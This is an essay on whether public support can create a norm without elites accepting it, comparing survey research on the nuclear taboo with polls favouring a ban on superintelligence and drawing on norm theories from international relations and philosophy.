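# Can Public Support for a Ban Create a Norm Without Elite Acceptance? Nuclear Weapons and Superintelligence

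## What is a norm, and who has to hold it?

Scholars of international relations use the term "nuclear taboo" for a claimed norm against using nuclear weapons, especially against using them first. No state has used one in war since August 1945, but researchers disagree about who keeps the norm in force. In survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a scenario and compare their answers, many Americans approve of a nuclear strike, while officials and officers are more reluctant. Some scholars infer that leaders hold the taboo and the public does not. The positions are reversed in a newer dispute over artificial intelligence. In polls, majorities support prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, yet companies keep trying to build it and no government has banned it. If leaders can uphold a norm that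 much of the public would drop, can the public create one that leaders have not accepted? The answer depends partly on evidence and partly on what a norm is.

### Norms, attitudes, laws and policies

A norm is a shared expectation about how a given kind of actor ought to behave. Those actors recognise the expectation, and other people enforce it with approval or blame. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report general agreement on a shorter definition: "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Under both definitions, a norm applies to a particular kind of actor, such as soldiers, doctors or states.

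A taboo is a norm so strong that people do not weigh the costs and benefits of breaking it. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, a history of the nuclear taboo, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) defines the taboo as the belief about non-use rather than non-use itself. A government might leave its weapons unused for decades purely out of fear of retaliation, and its restraint would then be no evidence of a norm. Tannenwald concedes that the word "taboo" fits the nuclear case imperfectly. When she wrote, no treaty forbade all use of the weapons, and the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty let five states keep them, pending disarmament, and prepare to use them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, forbids any use but binds only the states that have joined it. She still considers non-use a taboo, partly because of the dread of what would follow a first use and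 partly because leaders themselves talk and think as if a taboo existed.

Norms are easy to confuse with attitudes, laws and policies. An attitude is one person's view for or against something, and a poll adds up attitudes. A law is an explicit rule that a state issues and enforces. Posner and Rasmusen's *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* defines a norm as a social rule that doesn't depend on the government to issue or enforce it. A policy is a course of action that a government or company has chosen for now and can reverse without owing anyone an excuse.

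A country can have a law against bribery, and people who condemn it, without having a working norm against it. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book on social norms, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri imagines a culture where many people strongly condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and people tolerate it. Someone at a licensing counter there pays a bribe, expecting that everyone else in the queue will pay too and that nobody will think worse of her for it. If a pollster asked her about bribery afterwards, she would condemn it, and so would most of the others in the queue.

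Conversely, people may follow a norm that they privately dislike. Bicchieri writes that many women in a community may dislike wearing a veil, yet all wear it because each believes the others think she ought to. Each may even take the others' compliance as a sign of religious conviction. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where people privately share a view but each thinks she is alone in holding it.

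There is some evidence that attitudes and conduct differ in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites 1969 research on racial discrimination in which people's behaviour depended mainly on what they believed society told them to do, rather than on what they personally thought right. It describes the wider evidence linking personal attitudes to action as mixed. This is a reason to interpret any poll on a ban carefully. A poll records what respondents themselves think ought to happen, and almost none of those asked about superintelligence will ever have to decide whether to build it.

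### The elites in the two cases

Elites here are the people who decide on the conduct in question or directly advise on it. For nuclear weapons, this group is small. Tannenwald recounts that Harry Truman refused to give the military custody of the bomb, and that from 1946 a civilian commission held the weapons while the president alone had authority over their use. The group also includes the officials and senior officers who advise on a strike or would carry one out, and the legislators who shape nuclear policy. Ordinary voters choose the president but have no part in the decision to use nuclear weapons.

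For superintelligence, the relevant elites again include officials and legislators, but also the heads of the companies developing AI. A government restrains itself when it refrains from a nuclear strike, but a ban on superintelligence would mostly restrain those companies. Two groups might therefore accept a norm against building it, and the government has the power to coerce the companies.

Elite uptake means that elites accept a norm as binding on themselves. It comes in degrees and can show in law, policy, conduct or the justifications elites give. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the United States' explanations of why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. If no norm against land mines had been emerging, it would have had nothing to explain. Such an excuse is weak uptake, much less than signing a treaty but more than indifference. Researchers can look for these justifications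 as evidence of a norm even where behaviour has not changed.

### The life cycle of an international norm

Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the development of a successful norm among states. In the first, emergence, people with strong convictions, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, name and frame an issue and try to persuade governments to take it up. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker shaken by what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859, did this for the protection of the wounded and of medical staff in war. Norm entrepreneurs usually need an organisation to work from, and they always face existing rival norms. Dunant's circle, for example, had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical personnel as spoils of war.

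If the entrepreneurs win over a critical mass of states, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage begins, a cascade in which other states quickly adopt it. Unlike the pioneers, these states act because they want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of, and the early adopters press them with praise, censure and sometimes material sanctions. In the third stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm, just as few now debate whether women should vote.

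Women's suffrage is Finnemore and Sikkink's best-measured case. The first stage ran for more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to about 1930, when twenty states had given women the vote. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink draw a tentative rule from this case and the campaign against land mines that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm. They offer no theory of why the threshold is a third, and they stress that many norms never tip.

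Support from many states is also not enough, because some states are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to banning land mines because they made them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. Critical states need not be unanimous, though. The United States refused to join the land mine treaty and the norm spread anyway, and the political scientist Petrova argues that the norms against land mines and cluster munitions took off partly because great powers opposed them. It is doubtful how far this applies to superintelligence. A mine ban protects people wherever armies respect it, even if other armies ignore it. But if one superintelligent system anywhere could endanger everyone, a ban covering a third of the world's states, none of them home to a leading developer, would achieve very little.

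### Norms as conditional preferences

Bicchieri starts from individuals instead of states, and she gives exact conditions. Take a rule of behaviour R, for a type of situation S, in a population P. In *The Rules We Live By* she counts R as a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P consists of people who

- know that R exists and applies in S, and
- prefer to follow R in S, on condition that they believe enough of P follows it, and also believe that enough of P expects them to follow it. For some people this second belief has to include the possibility of punishment or reward.

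A belief about what others do is an empirical expectation, and a belief about what others think one ought to do is a normative expectation. Bicchieri uses the term "conditional followers" for people who prefer to follow a rule if they hold both beliefs. They may not hold both at a given moment, so a norm in Bicchieri's sense can exist while hardly anyone obeys it.

The conditional preference separates a social norm from a moral rule. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri 2014) gives the example of a man who has not paid his dues because he knows that nobody pays. People accept that as a reason, but they would not accept "all my fellow soldiers did it" from someone who had murdered prisoners.

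Norms of this kind matter where private and common interests pull apart, and Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what they change. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Without a norm, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation. A norm of cooperation, with the sanctions that come with it, reorders the outcomes:

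| Outcome for a player | Without a norm | With a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | second best | best |
| Both defect | third | second best |
| Defects while the other cooperates | best | third |
| Cooperates while the other defects | worst | worst |

With the norm in place, there are two stable outcomes, and the players' expectations determine which one occurs. Cooperating is now the better choice if each player expects the other to cooperate, but both still defect if each expects the other to defect.

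If competition between AI developers has this structure, the head of a company might sincerely prefer to hold back if the others did, but keep building because they don't. If nearly all the heads were like that and knew of a rule against building, a norm would already exist under Bicchieri's definition, even though none of them followed it. In ordinary speech, this would be at most a potential norm. Bicchieri also expects that all members of a small group would need to have this conditional preference for a norm to exist. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, so one or two heads without the preference could be enough to prevent a norm.

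In *Revising Rules, Shifting Schemas*, Bruner and Muldoon rank this theory among the most influential accounts of norms, but they find it underdeveloped for predicting which strategy will change a norm. It is better for identifying what would have to be true of company heads than for working out how to make it true.

### Whose acceptance counts

The two accounts give different weight to the public. For Finnemore and Sikkink, states adopt norms, so acceptance happens in governments. Citizens apply pressure earlier. They argue that before the tipping point, little changes without a strong domestic movement. Before 1930, for example, no country gave women the vote without one. Such a movement need not begin with majority support. When the suffragists started, most women in the world did not yet share their view of women's interests.

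On Bicchieri's account, who has to hold a norm depends on how we define the population. If the population is AI developers, the public is not part of it. If it is the whole nation, the public's expectations count, but almost no member will ever face the situation the norm governs. Bicchieri and Mercier, in *Norm and Beliefs*, suggest a way to resolve this by describing the relevant others as "people whose behavior and judgment they care about". A majority of the public then matters to a company head to the extent that he cares what they think or fears what they can do.

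Other theorists give a larger role to people who can punish violations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such views. The sociologist James Coleman held that norms arise where one party's activity harms others at no loss to itself, and that the norm corrects this by attaching sanctions to the activity. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood hold that norms function to make people accountable to one another, so that they can praise and blame. Either view gives a worried public an obvious role, because it bears a risk that somebody else is creating.

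On several of these definitions, "a norm without elite uptake" is close to a contradiction. If a norm for developers must be one they recognise, then a rule they think doesn't concern them is not yet a norm for them, however many voters favour it. Similarly, an international norm cannot reach its tipping point before governments adopt it. Coleman's view leaves the most room for such a norm, since the people a rule restrains may detest it, but even they must know the rule and take the penalty into account. Using these definitions to conclude that a majority cannot create a norm alone would assume what needs to be shown.

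It remains unclear whether a majority can cause elites to accept a norm, or enforce one on them. Bicchieri's conditions allow for people who conform only because they expect a penalty, so a company head could accept a ban while thinking it foolish. The public can sometimes put pressure on companies directly. Finnemore and Sikkink mention the environmental campaign against McDonald's foam sandwich boxes as an exception to the usual route through the state. Because that route depends on legislators and officials, who are elites themselves, forcing a ban on companies would normally require the government to take it up first.

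Passing a law may not create a norm. Bicchieri and Mercier observe that laws against female genital cutting rarely work where the community still expects families to practise it, because a law too far from existing norms loses credibility and people who break it suffer no stigma. If the polls are right, most of the public would already support a ban on superintelligence, and the gap would instead be between the law and what the industry does.

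### Founding a norm and sustaining one

Founding a norm, or bringing it into existence, can need a different explanation from sustaining it, or keeping it in force. Bicchieri notes that people value reciprocity because markets and politics depend on trust. This helps explain why norms of reciprocity last, but not how they began. The people who found a norm can also differ from those who sustain it. After 1930, countries gave women the vote without any domestic movement demanding it, which had not happened before.

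Much of the pressure that created the nuclear taboo came from outside the American government and went against its declared wishes. In 1945 the bomb carried no special stigma, and about 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use on Japan. Truman contributed to the taboo early on by halting further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki and afterwards treating the bomb as unlike other weapons. During the 1950s, on Tannenwald's account, a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons worked to stigmatise the bomb, while the Eisenhower administration resisted them and promoted a rival norm of selective use. The taboo began to become established in institutions and in decision-makers' beliefs only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

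Survey experiments with present-day Americans and officials are therefore evidence about who sustains the nuclear taboo, which others founded decades ago. The polls on superintelligence concern a norm that nobody has founded yet.

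## How much of the American public would approve nuclear use?

Older polls suggested that Americans had turned against using nuclear weapons. A large majority approved of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, but in a 2015 poll only 46 per cent called them the right thing to do, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). But respondents gave up nothing by disapproving seventy years later, and the pollsters did not ask what they would have accepted instead, such as an invasion of Japan. Political scientists therefore began to write scenarios in which refusing to use a nuclear weapon has harmful consequences, and to vary how severe those consequences are.

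### Raising the price of restraint

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, ran the experiment that later work builds on. Respondents read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was developing a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, and the American president could attack the site with either conventional or nuclear missiles. In every version, the nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success and both strikes would kill about the same number of civilians. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to three groups and varied only the conventional strike's chance of success, which was 90, 70 or 45 per cent.

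In the first group, where conventional missiles would work as well as nuclear ones, fewer than one in five people preferred the nuclear strike. The share was about half in the third group, where the conventional strike was only half as likely to work as the nuclear one.

People who hold a taboo in the strict sense do not weigh costs and benefits, so the odds should have had little effect on their answers. The effect was large, and Press and colleagues conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and shows few signs of treating it as unthinkable. The aversion does exist, since most people in the first group picked the conventional weapon when given two that were equally effective.

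In the study by Press and colleagues, respondents who opposed the nuclear strike seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Such reasoning is about consequences, so it counts against a taboo, but it is less clear that it counts against a norm. Someone who fears a precedent must think that other governments hold back partly because the United States does, and this is close to the conditional preference that Bicchieri considers central to social norms.

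### Hiroshima moved to Iran

A strike on a terrorist weapons site is unusually easy to justify. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used a much harder case, an attack on a city full of civilians, in a scenario modeled on Truman's choice in 1945. The United States imposes economic sanctions on Iran, Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress declares war. The war has killed more than 10,000 American service members by the time the president has to decide how to end it (War on the Rocks, *When the world's at stake*). He can send the army on to Tehran, where another 20,000 Americans will probably die, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock the Iranian government into unconditional surrender.

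The polling company YouGov presented this story to a representative sample of Americans in July 2015. American losses from the invasion were 20,000 in every version, but the attack on Mashhad varied. One group read about a conventional air raid that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, another about a nuclear strike that would kill the same number, and a third about a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million.

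Respondents first said which option they preferred. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 67 per cent preferred the conventional raid to the invasion, and 55.6 per cent preferred the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people. A little under half preferred the nuclear strike when it would kill 2 million.

When the death toll was held at 100,000, making the attack nuclear reduced support by about eleven percentage points, so Americans did object to nuclear weapons as such. But the objection was small compared with the two-thirds of respondents who were willing to kill 100,000 civilians by other means. Much of the support for the nuclear strike therefore seems to come from a weak norm against killing foreign civilians, and the nuclear taboo would have had to provide nearly all the restraint. Raising the death toll twentyfold also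 made surprisingly little difference to support.

### Preferring a strike and approving one

The most widely quoted result of the Iran experiment is that about 60 per cent of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to spare 20,000 soldiers. This figure comes from a separate approval question, in which respondents were asked whether they would approve of the strike if the president had decided on it, rather than which option they would prefer. Someone can prefer the invasion and still approve of a president who bombs Mashhad, because she thinks the choice was hard or was his to make.

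Approval was close to 60 per cent for both nuclear strikes, although preference was lower for the deadlier one. At 2 million deaths, approval exceeded preference by about eleven points, so at least one respondent in ten preferred to continue the ground war but would still have approved of the president's decision to bomb.

The preference question better shows what citizens think should happen. But approval may matter more for a norm, because people enforce norms by blaming those who break them. A public that would not choose a nuclear strike but would forgive one does little to sustain the nuclear taboo. Sagan and Valentino reach a similar conclusion, writing that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use during a war.

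The respondents' other answers help explain their approval. Support was higher among Republicans, older people and those who favoured the death penalty for murder. A large majority of those who favoured the nuclear strike also said that the Iranian people bore some responsibility for it because they had not overthrown their government. These respondents seem to have believed that civilians can deserve punishment for what their rulers do, which is a moral view rather than a decision to set morality aside.

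### How many lives, and which options

The 2015 survey fixed American losses at 20,000, so it could not show how much support depends on that number. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) varies it. The researchers gave the Iran story to 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024, with projected American deaths ranging from 100 to 40,000. Another version gave no number and said that fighting on would cause political tension and public opposition at home. As in the earlier experiment, the nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians, and the United States would win the war whether or not it used nuclear weapons.

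When no troop losses were mentioned, 13.8 per cent of respondents preferred the smaller nuclear strike and 14.8 per cent the larger one. When 100 American lives were at stake, more than 20 per cent preferred a nuclear strike. When 40,000 lives were at stake, support was 50 per cent for the smaller strike and 35.9 per cent for the larger.

These figures roughly divide the sample into three groups. About one person in seven would use a nuclear weapon on a city even when the story mentions no soldiers' lives to save, and clearly holds no taboo. Roughly another third seem to weigh the lives a strike would take against the American lives it would save, since support for the smaller strike rises by 36 points as the American losses grow. The remaining half refuse even at 40,000 American deaths. Some of them may hold a taboo, but others might approve a strike at a higher number. Many respondents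 who chose the ground war wrote that killing civilians was morally unacceptable. Others feared that a strike would turn the world against the United States and make other countries feel free to use their own nuclear weapons.

Support in this experiment was well below the 2015 level, but that doesn't show that Americans have changed their minds. The 2024 respondents were paid volunteers from an online platform, chosen to include equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and about 85 per cent had at least some college education. The increase within the experiment is more informative than the difference between the two surveys, because the researchers assigned the versions at random.

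The researchers also tested whether the list of options matters. Later in the survey, they told all respondents that the military had found two possible targets in the city, so the president could now choose between the ground war, a strike killing 100,000 and a strike killing 2 million.

| Strike in the first question | Chose it at first | Chose either strike from the longer list | Of these, the smaller strike | Of these, the larger strike |
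|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% | 34.9% | 5.1% |

People who had first considered killing 2 million became much more willing to use a nuclear weapon when they could kill 100,000 instead. One of them wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain". The smaller strike was a new and less terrible option, which explains part of the increase. But both groups ended up with the same three options and differed only in the question they had answered earlier, and the group that had started with 2 million deaths was still almost eight percentage points more likely to choose a nuclear strike. An earlier question would not sway people with a firm rule against nuclear use, so a fair number of respondents did not have one.

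In the same experiment, Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to prefer the smaller strike (43.5 per cent against 20.6). The researchers also scored everyone on eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and agreement that some people deserve to suffer. Among respondents who endorsed at least five of the eight, the share preferring the smaller strike was almost identical in the two parties, at 46.9 and 46.7 per cent. But several of the items, on guns, abortion and the southern border, concern partisan issues, so the score may partly measure party affiliation.

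In most polls about war, women are less hawkish than men. In this study, however, they were more likely than men to support a nuclear strike whenever the story gave a number of American deaths, and less likely when it gave none. The researchers suggest that women cared more about protecting the troops. Sagan gave a similar explanation for the 2015 sample, in which women were at least as willing as men to use the bomb. If this is right, approval in these experiments reflects loyalty to one's own side more than enthusiasm for nuclear weapons.

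### Other countries and other attackers

Americans don't seem to be unusual in their willingness to approve nuclear use, although their country is the only one that has used nuclear weapons in war. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) put similar questions to people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Joshua Schwartz's *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024) describes the results as largely the same as in the American studies, with majorities or near majorities approving of a nuclear strike by their own government if it offered a military advantage or saved their soldiers' lives. All four countries are democracies that have nuclear weapons, or in Israel's case are widely believed to, so the result may not hold for countries without them.

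Schwartz ran three survey experiments in the United States and one in India, adapting the earlier scenarios to vary which country carries out the strike. A person with a taboo against nuclear use should condemn it whoever is responsible, while someone loyal to her own side might excuse only her own government and perhaps its friends. The experiments also tested whether American nuclear use would bring a harsh reaction abroad, as American planners have long expected. NSC 68, an influential 1950 policy document, predicted that even people in allied countries would doubt the justice of an American nuclear war.

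He found no statistically significant difference in approval between a nuclear strike by the respondents' own government and one by an ally or partner, and respondents did not judge the ally's strike to be less moral. Approval was lower for a strike by a country without such ties, but still quite high. The same drop appeared when the weapons were conventional. It therefore reflects a general suspicion of force used by outsiders and is not evidence of a special norm against nuclear weapons.

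Schwartz's explanation should be treated with some caution. His theory that people regard violence as virtuous when it protects their group fits the results. But before seeing the data, he had registered a prediction that people would judge allies more harshly than their own government, and the study found no significant difference. This does not prove that people judge the two exactly alike. Even so, high approval for several different attackers is hard to reconcile with a widespread taboo.

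Other researchers have found much more opposition. In work by Lauren Sukin that Schwartz reviews, majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. Smetana and Onderco (2023) found that Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one in a war with NATO over the Baltic states.

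In both studies, the target could strike back with nuclear weapons. Schwartz therefore considers them easy tests of the norm, because a respondent who fears retaliation will oppose the strike whether or not she recognises any norm. Neither Iran in the 2015 scenario nor the site in Syria could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The two sets of results are compatible if many people oppose nuclear use mainly when it endangers them. They are also compatible if a norm strengthens ordinary caution but is too weak to hold without it. The surveys do not distinguish these possibilities well.

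### Reminders, images and counter-arguments

Critics of the Iran experiment have also asked what respondents were thinking about when they answered. The story presented a military problem and death tolls, but didn't mention that attacking civilians is illegal or describe what a nuclear explosion does to a city. Respondents might have a norm against such attacks but fail to apply it because nothing in the story brought it to mind.

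Support for the nuclear strike fell when Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) prompted respondents to think about the ethical norms of war. It also fell when Koch and Wells (2021) gave some respondents vivid information about how a nuclear attack would harm civilians, and when Bowen, Goldfien and Graham (2023) told respondents about environmental damage and other harms. In an unpublished study, Post and Sechser found that statements by leaders and experts against nuclear use could also lower support. Schwartz, who surveys this work, accepts that public support can be reduced but finds no evidence of an absolute prohibition in these studies.

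These results suggest that approval in the Iran scenario depends partly on what people are thinking about. A norm that people forget until someone mentions it is weak, but it still exists. In an actual crisis, journalists, lawyers, churches and foreign governments would presumably mention it constantly. But the president and everyone else who wanted the strike would be arguing for it, and each of these experiments tested messages on only one side.

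Sagan and Valentino (2025) tried to correct for this in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* by showing respondents arguments for and against a nuclear strike together, to see which still persuaded people after they had read a reply. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, published by CISAC, the Stanford security centre that Sagan co-directs, reports that most messages had limited effects, which counter-arguments largely cancelled. Support fell when respondents considered that an American strike might set a precedent, encouraging other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, and it stayed lower even after they read the reply. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

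Opponents of the Syrian strike seemed to have the same reason in 2013, and finding it again in a study with a different design makes it more credible. It also limits what we can expect from Carpenter and Montgomery's legal and moral reminders, which lower support in a survey but might not keep doing so during a national argument about whether to save American soldiers. The 2025 experiment cannot settle the matter, because its respondents read a few paired messages rather than living through weeks of argument. They also had no reason to trust one speaker over another, as they would if the messages came from their own party or from generals.

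### Approving of both the bomb and a ban

In a survey by Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), 65 per cent of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. If close to 60 per cent would also approve of the strike on Iran, at least about a quarter of Americans hold both views, and possibly many more.

Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026), looked for this overlap directly. In June 2023, they surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries on six continents, matching each national sample to the country's age and gender balance. They asked three questions about deterrence: whether respondents would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on an ally, whether they would approve after a nuclear attack, and whether their own country should build nuclear weapons,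 or more of them if it already had some. They asked three more about disarmament: whether nuclear use can be morally justified, whether the United States should reduce its arsenal, and whether respondents supported the prohibition treaty.

In every country, most respondents gave at least one answer in favour of nuclear weapons and at least one against them. The most common pattern was moderate support for both deterrence and disarmament. Ignorance does not seem to explain this, because the pattern persisted among veterans, people with graduate degrees, people who worked on policy and people who often read about politics.

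Sukin and colleagues suggest several ways these views could be compatible. People might want deterrence for their own country and disarmament for others. They might prefer a world without nuclear weapons but want protection for as long as the weapons exist. Or they might treat disarmament as a distant goal and deterrence as a present need, as several American presidents have done. The survey does not show which explanation is correct.

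Some of the overlap is also less contradictory than it looks. Someone might support the prohibition treaty and want the United States to cut its arsenal, but approve of nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack on an ally. She would have moderately competing views on Sukin and colleagues' scale, yet she could consistently believe that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons first, which is the central part of the nuclear taboo. That belief is much harder to reconcile with approving of a nuclear response to a conventional attack, or of the strike on Mashhad.

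The clearest apparent contradiction is a YouGov survey of 1,500 Americans, conducted in summer 2025 for Charli Carpenter's Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts. UMass Amherst reports that 83 per cent said another nuclear strike on an area populated by civilians should never be legally permissible. The figure was the same among serving soldiers and veterans as among the general public. More than half of each group also wanted far stricter conditions for any nuclear launch than current American policy sets. Asked for the most important reasons never to use nuclear weapons, respondents most often chose environmental catastrophe and the indiscriminate effects on civilians.

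In 2015, close to 60 per cent of Americans would have approved of the kind of attack that 83 per cent in 2025 wanted the law to forbid. The ten years between the surveys might account for some of the difference. Carpenter thinks recent nuclear threats may be strengthening the public's desire for safeguards. But the difference between the questions probably matters more. The Massachusetts survey question was about a general rule and mentioned no downside to it. In the Iran experiment, respondents had to choose between two stated policies, and 20,000 Americans would die under one of them.

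People often support a rule and then excuse a breach of it in a hard case. They may believe that the law should forbid bombing cities and also that a president who broke it to end a war should be forgiven. Neither survey is therefore a truer measure of public opinion. The 83 per cent is evidence that Americans know and endorse a rule, and the 60 per cent is evidence that many would not punish a leader who broke it under pressure. A taboo would require the public both to endorse the rule and to be willing to punish leaders who break it.

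### From the scenario to a real war

Sagan and Valentino admit that a written story cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945. They infer that their experiment is a conservative test, because people in the middle of a terrible war would be more willing to use nuclear weapons than people answering a questionnaire at home. This is plausible, but a real crisis would also intensify the fear of escalation and the emotional effect of pictures of burned children, which could reduce support.

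The war that the United States and Israel entered with Iran on 28 February 2026 allows a partial check on these results. *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026), based on a survey for the Institute for Global Affairs, reports that 62 per cent of Americans opposed a ground invasion. It also reports that 55 per cent said it would be morally unacceptable to strike electricity, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians, though half of Republicans found this acceptable. These respondents seem much more protective of Iranian civilians than those of 2015, two-thirds of whom preferred a conventional raid that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians.

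However, the comparison is loose, because the institute did not ask whether Americans would approve of a nuclear strike on Iran. When it published its results, thirteen American service members had died, compared with more than 10,000 in the scenario. The United States had also started the real war, while in the scenario it was responding to an attack. The experiments imply that support for extreme measures grows with American losses, so low support after thirteen deaths is about what one would expect.

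The real war is more useful for testing two assumptions in the scenario. One is that the only alternative to a nuclear strike is an invasion. Most Americans in 2026 opposed invading Iran, and a respondent who wanted neither option could not say so in a forced choice between them. However, Sagan argued that approval of nuclear use remained strong even when diplomacy was an equal alternative, according to the Harvard Crimson (2017). The forced choice may therefore exaggerate support without being its main cause.

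The other assumption concerns the president, whom the scenario leaves unnamed, so respondents can imagine a careful person who has listened to his advisers. In February 2026, shortly before the war, 92 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of independents had little or no trust in Donald Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons, compared with 20 per cent of Republicans, according to AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump’s decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026). AP-NORC is a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. During the war, only 27 per cent of the public trusted him on the matter, according to its *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran* (2026).

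Presidents have often gained support at the start of a war, which political scientists call the rally-round-the-flag effect. The University of Maryland's *War with No Rally* (2026) describes its absence in the Iran war, while noting that Trump's other unpopular actions make the war's effect on his ratings hard to isolate. An approval figure of 60 per cent for an unnamed president could therefore be too high for one whom most of the country distrusts. But a voter who would condemn a nuclear strike by Trump and excuse one by a president of her own party is acting on distrust of Trump rather than a norm against nuclear use.

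Hypothetical scenarios are good evidence against the claim that most Americans regard nuclear use as unthinkable. Many respondents chose a nuclear strike after a few minutes' thought, and their answers changed with the number of soldiers they could save. The scenarios are much weaker evidence of how many Americans would support a particular strike, because that figure depends on the enemy, the losses, the other options and the person giving the order. The questions also cover only what respondents themselves prefer or would approve. On Bicchieri's account, a norm depends on what people believe others do and expect, and a respondent who would privately accept the bombing of Mashhad might still believe that most other people would condemn it. A president who also expected most people to condemn it might hold back, even if the public would have forgiven him.

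## Does the nuclear taboo rest with elites?

The people who would advise on, order or carry out a nuclear strike are a tiny and unusual part of the population. Press, Sagan and Valentino suggested in 2013 that these people's views on nuclear weapons might not differ dramatically from everyone else's. Other researchers have since found substantial differences between elites and ordinary citizens. If most citizens would forgive a nuclear strike but officials would still refuse to launch one, the taboo may rest with the officials. The political scientist Reid Pauly built a seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, on the similar idea that the American people, whatever norm they may hold, do not decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

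Survey answers showing that officials are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons would not be enough to establish that the taboo rests with elites. Officials might be reluctant because nuclear weapons seem useless to them, or because they expect the public to blame them for a strike. They might also have learned their reluctance from people outside government.

### Officers and legislators compared with citizens

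Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel survey experiments on the American public and on a highly elite group of military officers and strategists. The public was willing to support nuclear use, and the elites were significantly more reluctant. Logan surveyed one sample of the public before the war in Ukraine and another after it began, but he surveyed the elites only after it began. Because Russia's nuclear threats could have changed how anyone thought about nuclear weapons, he needed the later public sample to separate the effect of the war from differences between the elites and the public.

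Logan attributes the gap to the low salience of nuclear weapons, which matter little to most people when they judge politicians or vote, and to how little most people know about them. Someone who has hardly thought about nuclear weapons has no settled view on using them, so the details of a survey's hypothetical war can easily sway her. An officer who has studied escalation and fallout already has those considerations in mind. If this is right, members of the public who know or care more about nuclear weapons should answer more like officers. Logan found that they did, and that they were less likely than the rest of the public to support using nuclear weapons.

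Learning more about nuclear weapons could make a difference for many people. In a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, only 30 per cent of Americans said they were at least somewhat familiar with their country's nuclear weapons policy. The figure was 43 per cent for the effects of nuclear weapons and 40 per cent for the concept of deterrence. Respondents rated their own familiarity, and the survey did not test what they knew.

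Teaching people about nuclear weapons wouldn't necessarily make them as cautious as officers, because someone who already opposes the weapons may choose to read more about them. The experiments that gave randomly chosen respondents vivid information about a nuclear attack are better evidence that knowledge lowers support, though most messages lost much of their effect when respondents also read a reply.

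The gap also seems to depend on the question asked. In the 2025 University of Massachusetts survey, serving soldiers and veterans were exactly as likely as other Americans to say that the law should never permit another nuclear strike on a populated area. Most soldiers are not elites in the sense used here, so this result does not contradict Logan. But it may mean that military people and civilians endorse much the same rule and differ mainly in how readily they make exceptions.

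In *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons* (2022), Smetana and Onderco compared the views of 2,020 German citizens with those of 101 members of the Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament. YouGov asked both groups about nuclear sharing, the NATO practice under which the United States keeps nuclear weapons in several allied countries. The topics were the legitimacy of using the weapons, their value as a deterrent, the political benefits of hosting them, the prospect of withdrawing them and the feasibility of global disarmament.

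Elites and citizens differed substantially, but a summary published by the IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, calls the difference "neither linear nor simple". Neither group was enthusiastic about nuclear use, so German legislators were not restraining a public eager to use nuclear weapons. A random sample of 101 legislators has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, so the survey could detect only large gaps with any confidence.

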